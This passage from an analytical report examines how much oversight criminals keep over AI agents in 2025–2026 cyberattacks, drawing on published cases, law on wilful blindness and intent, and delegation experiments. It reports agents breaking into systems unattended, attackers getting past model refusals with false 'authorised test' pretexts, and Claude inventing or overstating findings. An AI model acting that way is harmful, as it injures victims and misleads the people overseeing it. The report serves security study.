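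Criminals' spending suggests that the gap matters to them. Average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, and SecurityBrief US reports especially strong demand for Gemini, Claude and coding tools. Criminals would have less reason to pay more for closed models if free ones worked as well. Some of the rise reflects hardware costs, however, since a large downloadable model is expensive to run. Clearer evidence comes from the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked the thirty AI companies. He tried more than a dozen ways of getting into a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all failed.

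An operator can use both commercial and local models. The system that Google found attacking computers soon after software updates was connected to several leading commercial models and to others that ran locally. Its operator could have used each kind for what it did best, although Google didn't report how he divided the work.

A modest difference in reliability matters a lot when nobody is watching an agent. Suppose one agent makes a serious mistake on 1% of its steps and another on 0.1%, and that each mistake is independent of the others. An agent with error rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing *n* steps without a serious mistake. Over 500 steps, that chance is 0.7% for the first agent and 61% for the second.

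An agent that can recover from its mistakes doesn't need to be as accurate. If the weaker agent noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate would also fall to 0.1%, and its chance of finishing would rise to the same 61%. The study that used the eight-stage task found that something like this decided which runs finished. All the groups of runs produced sound technical insights, but in the successful ones the model could withdraw a claim when new evidence contradicted it and work out which of its other conclusions depended on that claim. A person reading along might correct a model that lacks this ability, but in an unattended run the model builds on its mistake.

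Weaker agents therefore fail more often, but many of their failures do little harm. Google's analysts complain of AI-written attack code that doesn't work. After a maker of web software released two fixes on 21 October 2026, hundreds of these faulty programs appeared online. None of them broke into anything, but defenders had to spend time testing every one.

A more capable agent gets further before it goes wrong. In one of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. With that access, one mistaken command could delete every customer's records. The model that finished the eight-stage task was also one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a developer's internal test that summer.

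Suppose each mistake by the weaker agent above costs a victim $100, and each mistake by the stronger agent costs $10,000. Over 1,000 steps, the weaker agent would make ten mistakes and do $1,000 of damage, while the stronger agent would make one and do $10,000. These figures are invented, but they show how total damage can rise as agents improve. Strong closed models, which a provider monitors, may cause the most harmful failures, while weak models that nobody monitors may cause the largest number of failures.

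### How much supervision is left

The source of the model largely determines who can still stop the agent.

| How the criminal gets a model | Refusals | Who else can see what the agent does | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own account with a provider | Intact, though they may give way | The provider | The provider |
| A stolen or resold key | The same | The provider, any reseller, and the owner through the bill | The provider, the reseller or the owner |
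| A stranger's exposed server | Depend on the model installed there | The server's owner, if he looks | The server's owner |
| A downloaded model on his own machine | Removable | Nobody, unless the machine leaks | Nobody outside, short of seizing or disconnecting it |

Criminals have many exposed servers to choose from. The security firms SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running a popular program for self-hosted models, and about half could take actions as well as produce text, according to Infobae. Many of their owners probably never read the logs. But some of these servers are decoys, and a criminal can't easily tell which. The Skynet operators, who wanted to avoid account bans and stay anonymous, sent their instructions to a decoy run by a security company.

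The first premise of the larger claim is that criminals give agents broader permissions than lawful operators do. This holds for the operators in these cases if "permissions" means the settings in the harness. They removed approval steps, let agents break into live systems and forbade them to ask. The sample overrepresents careless operators, since a criminal who keeps his instructions off other people's servers is less likely to appear in it. The comparison with lawful users is also weak, because some of them remove the same approval steps.

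A criminal who runs an agent on a hosted model may supervise it very little, but the provider still monitors it. He didn't choose this monitoring and can't see it, and the provider looks more closely the more his requests resemble crime. A lawful user's agent on the same service goes through the same monitoring but gives the provider less reason to look. The criminal's agent could therefore get less supervision from its operator than the lawful user's agent does, but more from the provider.

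A provider can't replace an attentive operator, however. Its staff look for crimes, so they have no reason to notice that an agent has copied the wrong database or attacked the wrong company on a list of victims. They can also be slow. The month-long campaign and the three-week key ended long after an approval step would have caught the first bad action. A ban stops the model but doesn't undo what the agent has done, so mining software it installed will keep running and files it half encrypted will stay that way.

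## What criminals still check and decide

Five cases published between November 2025 and November 2026 give some idea of how closely operators supervise their agents. The main questions in each case are who chose the victims, who approved the agent's steps, who looked at the results, and how the people reporting the case could know. No reporter sees a whole operation. A company that hosts the model sees the operator's requests but not what he does elsewhere, and a company that repairs a victim's network sees only what the intruder did there.

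### Three points at which a person had to agree

The clearest record of approval steps is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It describes a 2025 campaign against roughly 30 organisations, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Operators entered the targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude then explored the targets' systems, several at once, with almost no guidance. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

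Anthropic names three points at which the operators had to give approval. The first came before the agent moved from looking for weaknesses to attacking them, and the second before it used stolen credentials to go further into a network. At the third, the operators decided which data to take and keep. Anthropic doesn't give the number of approvals per victim, but it estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

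People's share of the working time was smaller still. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, building an attack and using it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the short reviews went with the short jobs, the operator worked for roughly 3 to 6% as long as the agent did. These figures leave out the time the group spent building the harness from common security tools and its own connecting software.

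The third approval came so late that it was closer to an inspection of finished work. In the database example, Claude had logged in with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the results and sorted them by value before anyone reviewed what it had done. An operator could still have thrown the data away, but the break-in had already happened.

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made data up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. According to Anthropic, the group therefore had to validate every claimed result carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic doesn't explain who did the validating. Some of it may not have needed a person, since a program can test a password, but deciding whether a document is secret or just obscure takes somebody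 who knows the subject.

Anthropic estimated the division of labour from traffic on its own service. At its peak the group's system made several requests a second, far faster than a person could type, and Claude took in much more text than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. This is good evidence that nobody directed each action, but weaker evidence of how much people did overall, because an operator who opened a stolen file on his own computer or discussed it with a colleague would leave no trace in Anthropic's records. The true human share may therefore be larger than the estimate.

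Check Point Research, part of a company that sells network defences, notes that Anthropic published no technical traces that outsiders could look for to check its disclosure, and that independent researchers disputed it as a result.

### One short instruction for 1,200 websites

A year later, a criminal using Cairn, the system whose exposed control panels NorForge had found, supervised the agents far less. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* reports what Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at NorForge, saw while following the panels for about two weeks. From 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and succeeded at more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long and outlined some preferred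 ways of getting in.

A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of computing, or $50 for each success and a little over $4 for each site attempted. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that this is an estimate, not a billed amount, and that it is very hard to tell which models the agents used. Fagerland's best guess was that they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

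These numbers practically rule out close supervision. TechRadar reports that the agents spent about 23 hours on a site whether or not they got in. If so, 1,200 sites took about 27,600 hours of agent work in about three weeks, which means the agents were working on an average of about 55 sites at any moment. Nobody can follow 55 attempted break-ins at once. Close supervision would also have gained the criminals little, since a failed attempt cost about $4.

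The victims were of the same type and came from a short list of countries, which suggests that a person set those limits. Neither Reuters nor TechRadar explains how the 1,200 addresses were gathered, and a simple script could have collected them. The agents made their own choices within those limits. At one big company, which the operator may have picked, they found no weakness in the main application, so they searched records for other systems connected to the company. They found a control panel open to the internet and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had broken into it.

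Fagerland told Reuters that he had previously assumed such agents would need some supervision, and that they plainly no longer did. He was describing the break-ins, though, which don't earn money by themselves. TechRadar reports that the hacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems so that he could steal later. Someone would still have to decide which of the hundred shops to steal from. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents had taken, if any.

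There is strong evidence that no one approved individual steps, because Fagerland could read both the instructions and the agents' activity. It is less clear whether the operator read the results, because Fagerland could see what a control panel displayed but not who else was looking at it.

The break-ins themselves are better corroborated than those in the other four cases. Reuters independently reviewed the Cairn activity and identified the victims, which NorForge had not named. The appliance maker SharkNinja confirmed a break-in at a separate product-support site. The farm-equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The engine manufacturer Cummins was still investigating a report about a site that a supplier ran for it, and two smaller businesses acknowledged intrusions.

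Even so, only about one in twelve of the campaign's attempts succeeded. The Swedish news site Realtid, in *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, cites a success rate of around 10% for the AI hacking tools that NorForge has followed. An operator who works this way doesn't need to know why the agents failed to break into a given site, and never finds out.

### A beginner who let the agent fill in the gaps

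The fullest record of what an operator typed comes from a novice. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the research group OALABS obtained more than 1,000 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The attacker had copied the agents onto someone else's server. The owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's whole working folder and gave it to the researchers. The folder held his prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' internal reasoning.

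The attacker tended to give vague orders, such as "recon this", and Claude then researched the services it found, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the attack code, checked that it worked and collected the data. Even so, "this" had to refer to something, so he was at least pointing the agent at a target. He also came back often. There were more than 1,000 sessions and 14 known breaches, or about 70 sessions per breach, although many sessions must have been spent on failed attacks or other work.

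He delegated the decision of how to make money from the stolen data, which one would most expect a thief to keep. For each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report that explained how it had got in and estimated the dollar value of what it had collected. He then asked the agents for ways to cash in and eventually got a list that included extortion, selling the data or the access, fraud through company email and direct theft. Nothing in the sessions confirms that he made any money from the stolen data.

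Most of the agents' policy blocks came when the conversation turned to money. Across all the sessions, Claude produced nine such blocks and Codex one. Both models often correctly recognised that an authorised security tester has no reason to sell what he finds. The developers' safeguards at this point were the strictest check on the operation, but the attacker usually got past them.

He also failed to protect himself. He once asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name, education and LinkedIn profile, and he later confirmed his home internet address to the agent while looking into a possible break-in on one of his own machines. The agent made no mistake in either case. As one would expect of a beginner, he didn't see the risk in telling the agent who he was, even though this was among the most dangerous things he did to himself.

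Other beginners seem to have got less out of their agents. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of how attackers use AI, contrasts attackers who ended up with limited tools they could barely maintain with sophisticated attackers who built highly effective platforms. The 14 breaches show that a novice can succeed with very little supervision, but not how likely that is.

### Decisions made before the agent started

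In the two cases that Google published, the operators seem to have done most of their deciding in advance.

The first appeared in September 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected criminal, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems. There he built an attack system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for agents on scanning other systems and collecting credentials. The agents fixed problems when scans failed and changed network addresses, all without an operator. The system collected thousands of credentials in under six hours.

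A playbook lets its author control an agent by deciding beforehand what it should look for and what to do when it finds it. The author can reuse these decisions on every target. But a playbook can't cover every situation, and when the agent meets one it doesn't cover, the operator has to step in or the agent has to improvise. In this case the agents evidently improvised, at least when they met technical faults.

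It is less clear whether anyone was watching, since the attacker could have sat at the screen for all six hours. Google's account draws on Mandiant's investigations. Incident responders reconstruct an attack from its effects on the victim's systems, so they would probably not detect an operator who only watched. It is also unclear from the coverage who chose which other systems to scan, or what the attacker did with the credentials.

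At that stage Google had still seen no fully autonomous attack on a real target, but SiliconANGLE reports that Google had seen people trying to build tools for one. An alleged Chinese espionage group used Google's Gemini model to design a system that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself. Google shut down the accounts and other assets involved before the group got beyond trying to build it.

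By 16 November, Google's position had changed. It published a report on exploit_agent, the system that turns newly released software updates into attacks, and claimed that attackers had for the first time used AI to find and exploit weaknesses "without a human in the loop", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*. The headline calls this the first autonomous cyberattack, but Google's claim covers only finding and exploiting a weakness, not the other stages of an attack, such as choosing victims, searching a network once inside and making use of what is there.

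Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent*, an Italian account, is the most careful about what Google found. Google found the system on an attacker's server that anyone on the internet could reach. An operator had set it up to compare programs' code before and after each update. The server also held scripts for later stages of an attack, including some that explore a victim's network and others that remove rival intruders' tools. Finding these scripts doesn't establish whether an agent or a person ran them.

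The server held traces of victims, from which Google inferred an interest in French media, entertainment and education sites. Google didn't publish a verified list of victims or say how many intrusions succeeded. The Romanian news site Realitatea reports in *Google* (2026) that the server also held data stolen from the targeted organisations, so at least some attacks probably succeeded. It is unclear whether a person chose French sites or the system happened to find many that ran the software it was examining.

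Of the five, exploit_agent is the most likely to have run without approval at the stages Google describes, because its operator built it to run continuously. The Russian comments in its settings indicate little more than that the person who wrote them, or whoever he copied them from, knew Russian. The settings don't show how often the operator checked on the agent.

### How unusual these cases are

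Cases like these reach the news because they are striking. Anthropic warns that its September 2026 report describes the most notable and novel activity it had identified, not typical misuse. Even among these cases, the amount of human involvement varies widely.

At one end, the Russian-speaking criminal who used a downloaded attack framework let his agents find and exploit weaknesses unsupervised. A ShinyHunters affiliate came close to that. After breaking into a software company, the affiliate took the data of about 200 of its customers, then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let their holder into an account without a password. The tokens covered more than 40 organisations and took about 34 hours to collect. Agents did nearly all the work.

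In a less automated case, Claude acted more like a knowledgeable assistant to an attacker who apparently directed the intrusion from beginning to end. He found a flaw in a software vendor's website, used it to get in, and gave himself more access. Claude helped him understand the vendor's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk. He took data from thousands of the vendor's customers, many more organisations than the 200 that the more automated affiliate reached. The damage in a case is therefore a poor guide to how much supervision the agent had.

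Anthropic found that people generally still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. People also largely handled making money from the attacks. In one ShinyHunters case, the operators took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press the company for a ransom. The man with thousands of victims claimed that he had also collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had extorted, through their programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws.

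*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises a wider study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The holders of about 560 accounts (67.3%) used AI to write malicious software. Only about 54 (6.5%) used it to help them move around inside a network they had already broken into.

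An agent that carries an intrusion into a company's internal systems has to do that second kind of work, so the figure gives a rough idea of how rare such intrusions were on Anthropic's service. It isn't a count of unsupervised agents, though. The 6.5% would include someone who asked Claude a single question about reaching another machine, and it might leave out a criminal who attacks websites from outside, like the one Fagerland watched. One operation can also use several accounts, as the Chinese espionage group did. Writing malicious software can mean anything from a short conversation to a long unattended run.

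The figure is also getting old, since it stops in March 2026, before any of the criminal cases above became public. Reuters lists several others from the summer and autumn of 2026. In August Gambit Security, an Israeli firm, found Russian-speaking extortionists who had used an AI programming tool to break into seven organisations, and in September it documented a series of attacks with agents that reached 25 companies and at least 600,000 credit card records. Another firm, Bitsight, reported that talk about autonomous agents was rising sharply on criminal forums. Most banned accounts in that year probably belonged to people who used AI as a tool and supervised it closely because they were doing much of the work themselves. It is unclear whether that still holds at the end of 2026.

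### What the reporters gain and what they can't see

Almost everyone who publishes a case of this kind gains if the attack looks autonomous. Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that Google presented exploit_agent together with its own defence product and argued that people can't defend at human speed against threats that move at machine speed. Fagerland, who works for a security company, advises businesses to run agents that do the same things as the attackers, according to Realtid. Anthropic ended its account of the espionage campaign by arguing that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defenders.

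Rivalry over who saw it first may add to this. In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it believed was the first documented attack that AI had largely carried out at scale. Google claimed its own first a year later, after Fagerland had already described break-ins without human intervention. Each claim can be true because each uses its own definition, but a reader who sees only the headlines would think the same threshold had been crossed three times. Google had already reported the criminal use of Cairn and similar systems on 30 October, and it considered exploit_agent new because the system worked out weaknesses from software updates and attacked them directly.

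Some statements go against these interests, so they deserve more trust. Anthropic had no commercial reason to say that Claude invents results. Google's September statement that it had seen no fully autonomous attack system in use made its own report less dramatic. Hughes and colleagues distrust vendors' case studies, so they would probably not accept exploit_agent as a major event until Google publishes information about some victims.

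An AI provider that sees only requests to its own model will miss some human work, which makes operations look more autonomous than they were. But it also misses operators who run their own models, so Mishcon de Reya expects Anthropic's data to understate what the most capable attackers are doing. An attacker who has built his own system may leave it unsupervised for longer than anyone has seen.

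Three of the five cases came to light because the criminals were careless. Fagerland found control panels that their owners had left open, Google found an exposed server, and OALABS got its logs because a man kept his tools on a stranger's machine. Someone who neglects his own security probably also neglects to read his agent's results, so these three cases likely leave out the criminals who check the most.

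### What has gone and what remains

| Case | Who chose the victims | Who approved steps | Who reviewed results | How the reporter knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | The operators | The operators, at three points | The operators | Records of Claude's use |
| Beginner with 14 victims | The attacker | Usually nobody | The attacker, helped by the agent's reports | Session logs from a hijacked server |
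| Credential theft in six hours | The attacker chose the first victim; the rest is unclear | Nobody, for repairs and changes of address; the rest is unclear | Unclear | Investigation of an intrusion |
| Campaign against 1,200 sites | Apparently the operator, within limits that the agents stretched | Nobody | Unclear | Exposed control panels; Reuters checked the victims |
| exploit_agent | Unclear | Nobody, for finding and using weaknesses | Unclear | Files on an exposed server |

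Operators have largely stopped approving individual steps. The espionage group still approved a few important ones, but there is no good evidence that operators did even that in the four later cases. Operators can't watch a campaign live when it is as wide as the one Fagerland followed, and in a short campaign nobody can tell whether they were watching.

Checking an agent's work afterwards is the kind of oversight most likely to last, because stolen data is worth nothing until somebody uses it. As far as anyone has reported, every operator could also shut down their agents, and in some cases a provider or a server's owner could too. These two kinds of oversight can end a bad run or prevent the next one, but neither stops a harmful act while the agent is carrying it out.

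Operators still choose which company, country or type of business to target, but agents increasingly choose which systems to attack within that target. People still mostly decide how to make money, though the beginner's request for a list of ideas suggests that agents could decide this too.

Operators now do more of their work before the agent starts. In September 2026 Anthropic described Russian-speaking spies who had automated much of their operation. Agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. In the phishing campaigns, the human operator stepped in mainly to correct the agents between runs by editing a text file of instructions.

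That case complicates the premise that criminals in particular check less. The spies presumably had superiors to answer to, yet they too had replaced much of their step-by-step control with standing instructions. The Chinese campaign with its three approval points was a year older. Better models may explain the difference between the two groups, and between the Chinese campaign and the criminal ones, at least as well as the operators' motives do. When an agent needs less help, criminals, spies and ordinary programmers all have less reason to supervise it. None of the five cases includes a lawful operator running the same model on a comparable task, so the cases can show that some criminals check very little, but not that criminals check less than anyone else.

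## Whether an agent gives its operator deniability

A criminal may stop watching an agent because he loses more by watching it than he gains. The third premise of the larger claim adds another reason, that someone who never watched can later deny responsibility. "Deniability" covers four different things. An operator can deny that he was the one running the agent. He can admit running it but deny knowing what it was doing. He can admit knowing roughly what it was doing but deny intending a particular harm. He may also feel that the agent did it and he didn't, whether or not anyone accuses him. This feeling, called moral distance, won't help him against the police, but it may make a crime easier to commit.

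Denying intent also conflicts with denying identity. An operator who tells a court that he never meant his agent to wipe a hospital's records has admitted that the agent was his. If he expects nobody to find him, he only needs to deny that he was the operator.

### "It was not me"

Criminals hide their identity with rented servers, stolen accounts and false names, and they can do this whether or not they watch the agent. Leaving the agent alone might help a little, because connecting to it less often gives investigators fewer chances to trace the operator.

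In July 2026 an operator used agents to break into Taiwanese government systems, and the public still doesn't know who he was. The fullest summary is *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), by the security company Tenable. Between 1 and 4 July, starting from a single government portal, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. The operator had built the system from two free agent projects, including OpenClaw, and it could run up to eight agents in parallel. He then moved on to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies.

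Almost all of this comes from Dream, an Israeli security company that recovered a 160-megabyte archive of the agents' working files. The operator's internal messages were in Simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses, while the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. The choice of victims also matched what Chinese intelligence had sought before. Dream did not name a group. Tenable thought the operator was most likely a contractor or patriotic hacker close to the state, with a state operation close behind. It also considered that someone else might be posing as Chinese.

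No second company has confirmed the link to China. Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* that Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that the attacks came from overseas and combined manual work with AI agents, but it didn't mention China. Tenable says the ministry confirmed a "near-autonomous" attack, but the ministry's statement, as reported in the press, didn't go that far. According to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), the ministry said that investigators had determined the source but didn't disclose it, so the government may know more than the public does.

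The agents probably did little to create this doubt. Anyone can write messages in Simplified Chinese, and a state that wants to deny involvement in a break-in can hire a contractor without using any AI. The investigators' main clue also came from the agents' files.

Agents may also hide an operator by making him look like other operators. Tenable compared the Taiwan operator with a lone Chinese-speaking hacker and with an extortionist it calls JADEPUFFER. The three had no known connection, but their capabilities were strikingly similar, which Tenable attributes to the free tools they used. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits, so they may find it harder to tell groups apart when the habits come from the software. An operator using a popular agent would get this benefit even if he approved every step.

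### The records an agent leaves

An agent can't work without a record, because it relies on the text that the harness feeds back to the model to remember the job. That text is also a log of the crime. During a long run, the agent may also save notes, scripts and lists of targets. A careful human hacker can keep most of this in his head.

These records can be precise enough to date a crime. Trend Micro learned from leaked conversations with an agent that an operator it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040 had compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The conversations covered the intrusions from the first entry to movement inside the networks. Trend Micro matched them to published accounts of the same attacks and concluded that those accounts described the group it was tracking. In another case, researchers at Palo Alto Networks found a lone operator after his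 agent software exposed his working files. They place him in the Chinese city of Zhuhai with moderate confidence.

An operator can delete the records on his own machines, but he has to know where they are and remember to do it. That takes attention that a permissive overseer doesn't give. Leaving an agent alone for a week therefore tends to weaken the operator's claim that "it was not me", because evidence accumulates and nobody deletes it.

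A criminal may still prefer an agent to a human accomplice because an agent can't testify against him as an arrested accomplice could. Whether he is better off overall depends on how well he protects the agent's files.

### "I did not know"

Many crimes require the offender to know what he is doing. Courts have long been able to treat someone who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it as if he knew, a doctrine called wilful blindness. Suppose somebody pays a courier far too much to drive a car across a border and tells him not to open the boot. If the courier suspects drugs and takes care not to look, a court can treat him as if he knew about them.

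In the United States, the Supreme Court set out the modern test for willful blindness in a 2011 patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. An operator who suspects that his agent is stealing passwords and switches off its reports to avoid seeing them would probably meet both conditions. An operator who never opens the reports because he is running forty other agents might not meet the second.

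The doctrine therefore works against the motive in the third premise. An operator who leaves an agent alone out of laziness may truthfully say that he wasn't avoiding anything, but one who does it so that he can claim ignorance has taken a deliberate step to avoid the facts. Any message in which he explains that plan is evidence against him.

Most of the criminals in the published cases couldn't claim deniability, because they gave the orders. The "Skynet" operators told a model to keep finding targets and infecting them. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Blanchard and Satter that somebody in the Taiwan case had to choose whom to attack and set an objective. Tenable quotes Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, as saying that people had reportedly persuaded the model that the intrusion was an authorised test. An operator who makes up a lawful purpose for his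 agent shows that he knew the real purpose was unlawful.

Criminal law already covers deceiving a helper in this way. If a poisoner gives a nurse a syringe and tells her it contains medicine, the nurse is an "innocent agent" and the law treats the poisoner as the killer. US federal law similarly holds responsible anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself. An AI model isn't a person, so a court may prefer to call it a tool, but the operator is guilty either way.

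A criminal operator might be worse off with an agent than with a human accomplice who understood the plan. A gang leader can blame an accomplice for deciding to go further than planned, and prosecutors can charge both of them. Prosecutors can't charge a model, so an operator who worked alone is the obvious person to prosecute.

A claim of ignorance is more convincing when the order seemed lawful, as in the forum comment about an agent told to increase the bitcoin in an account. If the agent had never stolen anything before, its owner may have had no reason to think theft was likely. He would then not meet the first part of the test for wilful blindness, and not having watched the agent would help him. His claim gets weaker each time he runs the agent, particularly if he has read a report of an earlier theft. Low supervision can therefore strengthen a claim of ignorance, but chiefly for somebody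 who starts with an apparently lawful goal, which the operators of attack frameworks don't.

### "I did not mean that"

An operator who admits to a break-in may still say that the agent went too far. The Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, dealt with a version of this excuse in *United States v. Morris* (1991), a case about one of the first programs to spread by itself across the internet.

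In October 1988 Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, began writing a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how poor the security of computer networks was. The worm got in through programming errors, through trust between connected computers and by guessing passwords. Morris wanted it to spread widely without interfering with anyone's work, so he meant it to use little computing time. It would disappear from a computer when somebody shut it down, which typically happened every week or two.

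Morris also tried to keep copies of the worm from piling up on a computer. Before copying itself, the worm checked whether the computer already had a copy, and if the computer answered yes, the worm normally did not copy itself. But other programmers could have blocked it by making their computers falsely answer yes, so Morris had it copy itself anyway on every seventh yes. A computer that answered yes 70 times before its next shutdown would end up with about ten additional copies, and one that answered yes 7,000 times would end up with about a thousand. Morris had badly underestimated how many times each computer would be checked.

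Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. It spread much faster than he had expected, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or stopped responding. Morris contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. Each affected site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 on dealing with the worm.

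If the worm had been an AI agent, the excess copying would count as an agent failure. Morris hadn't ordered it, and he tried to stop it. A jury still convicted him, and he received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The law applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes damage or blocks their use, with a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued on appeal that the prosecution had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit found the punctuation inconclusive, so it compared the 1986 law with the 1984 version. Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage in 1984, but in 1986 it put "intentionally" only before the access. The judges concluded that the prosecution had to prove Morris intended the access but did not have to prove he intended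 the damage.

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorized access, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges rejected this too, because he had designed the worm to reach computers where he had no account. An operator with permission to use part of a network would face the same problem if he built an agent to break into the rest.

The ruling weakens the defence of an operator who orders a break-in and blames his agent for the damage. It is less clear how the ruling applies if the agent itself decides to break in. Morris chose how the worm would get in and wrote those methods into the program, whereas an AI agent may find a way in that its operator never thought of. A Senate committee explained at the time that Congress didn't want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The man whose agent cancelled a stranger's gym reservation could rely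 on that, and so perhaps could the owner of the bitcoin account. Even wilful blindness might not be enough to establish intent, because it substitutes for knowledge, and knowing that an agent will probably break in isn't quite the same as intending it to.

Congress has since rewritten the provision on damage, which now distinguishes three offences. Intentional damage carries the heaviest maximum penalties, reckless damage after an intentional break-in carries lighter ones, and other damage after an intentional break-in carries the lightest. A criminal who convinces a court that he didn't mean his agent to destroy a database might therefore get a shorter sentence for the damage. He would still be guilty of the break-in and of any theft or extortion he ordered.

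An operator who leaves an agent unsupervised may also lose lighter treatment. The Model Penal Code, a model law that many American states have drawn on, defines a person as reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An operator who has seen agents delete the wrong files, and then gives one control of a company's systems overnight without any approval steps, comes close to that definition. A beginner who has never considered the risk has a better excuse, because he didn't consciously disregard it. If an experienced criminal removes the approval steps, prosecutors can use that as evidence against him.

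The agent's log might show that the agent chose the destructive step by itself, which would be stronger evidence than the operator's word that he did not intend that step. But the log would also show everything he did order, and he couldn't use it as evidence without admitting that the agent was his.

### Moral distance

Most people dislike thinking of themselves as dishonest, which prevents some profitable cheating. Delegating the task might reduce that discomfort. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) tested this in three laboratory experiments. Participants either decided repeatedly how much money to share with a recipient or hired human agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. The paper suggests that people may delegate partly to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behaviour.

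*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on delegating to machines. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and had to report them. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents. Someone who reported ten sixes earned 60, so the most that anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents.

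One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote an explicit rule for each possible roll, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a two. Others chose whether the program would learn from past reports that were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second experiment, with 801 people, was the same except that participants could choose to report the rolls themselves.

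| How the participant reported | Share who stayed honest | 95% interval, delegation compulsory | 95% interval, delegation optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personally | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| By writing explicit rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| By choosing training data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

More people asked for a lie when they didn't have to spell it out exactly. Part of the drop in honesty with the least explicit method, a dial, may come from the dial itself. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so somebody who set it at random would count as honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed share. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial. This doesn't fully remove the doubt, because participants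 who left the dial near the middle out of indifference would also raise the reported total. The comparison between explicit rules and training data is less affected by this problem.

The second experiment bears most directly on the third premise. About half the participants delegated the task whichever method they were offered, 53% with explicit rules, 51% with training data and 50% with the dial. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, as they should if people look for deniability. Those who chose to delegate were also about as honest as those who had no choice about delegating. The vague methods made cheating more common, but there was no sign that they attracted people who wanted to cheat. Participants couldn't choose between a vague method and an explicit one, though, and the result might have been different if they could.

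Criminals mostly instruct their agents in ordinary language, so the third experiment, in which 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for an AI model, is closer to their situation. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules, and there was no good evidence that people asked the model to cheat more than they asked the human. Köbis and colleagues repeated the test with a tax return, where underreporting took money from the Red Cross. Participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically reliable difference.

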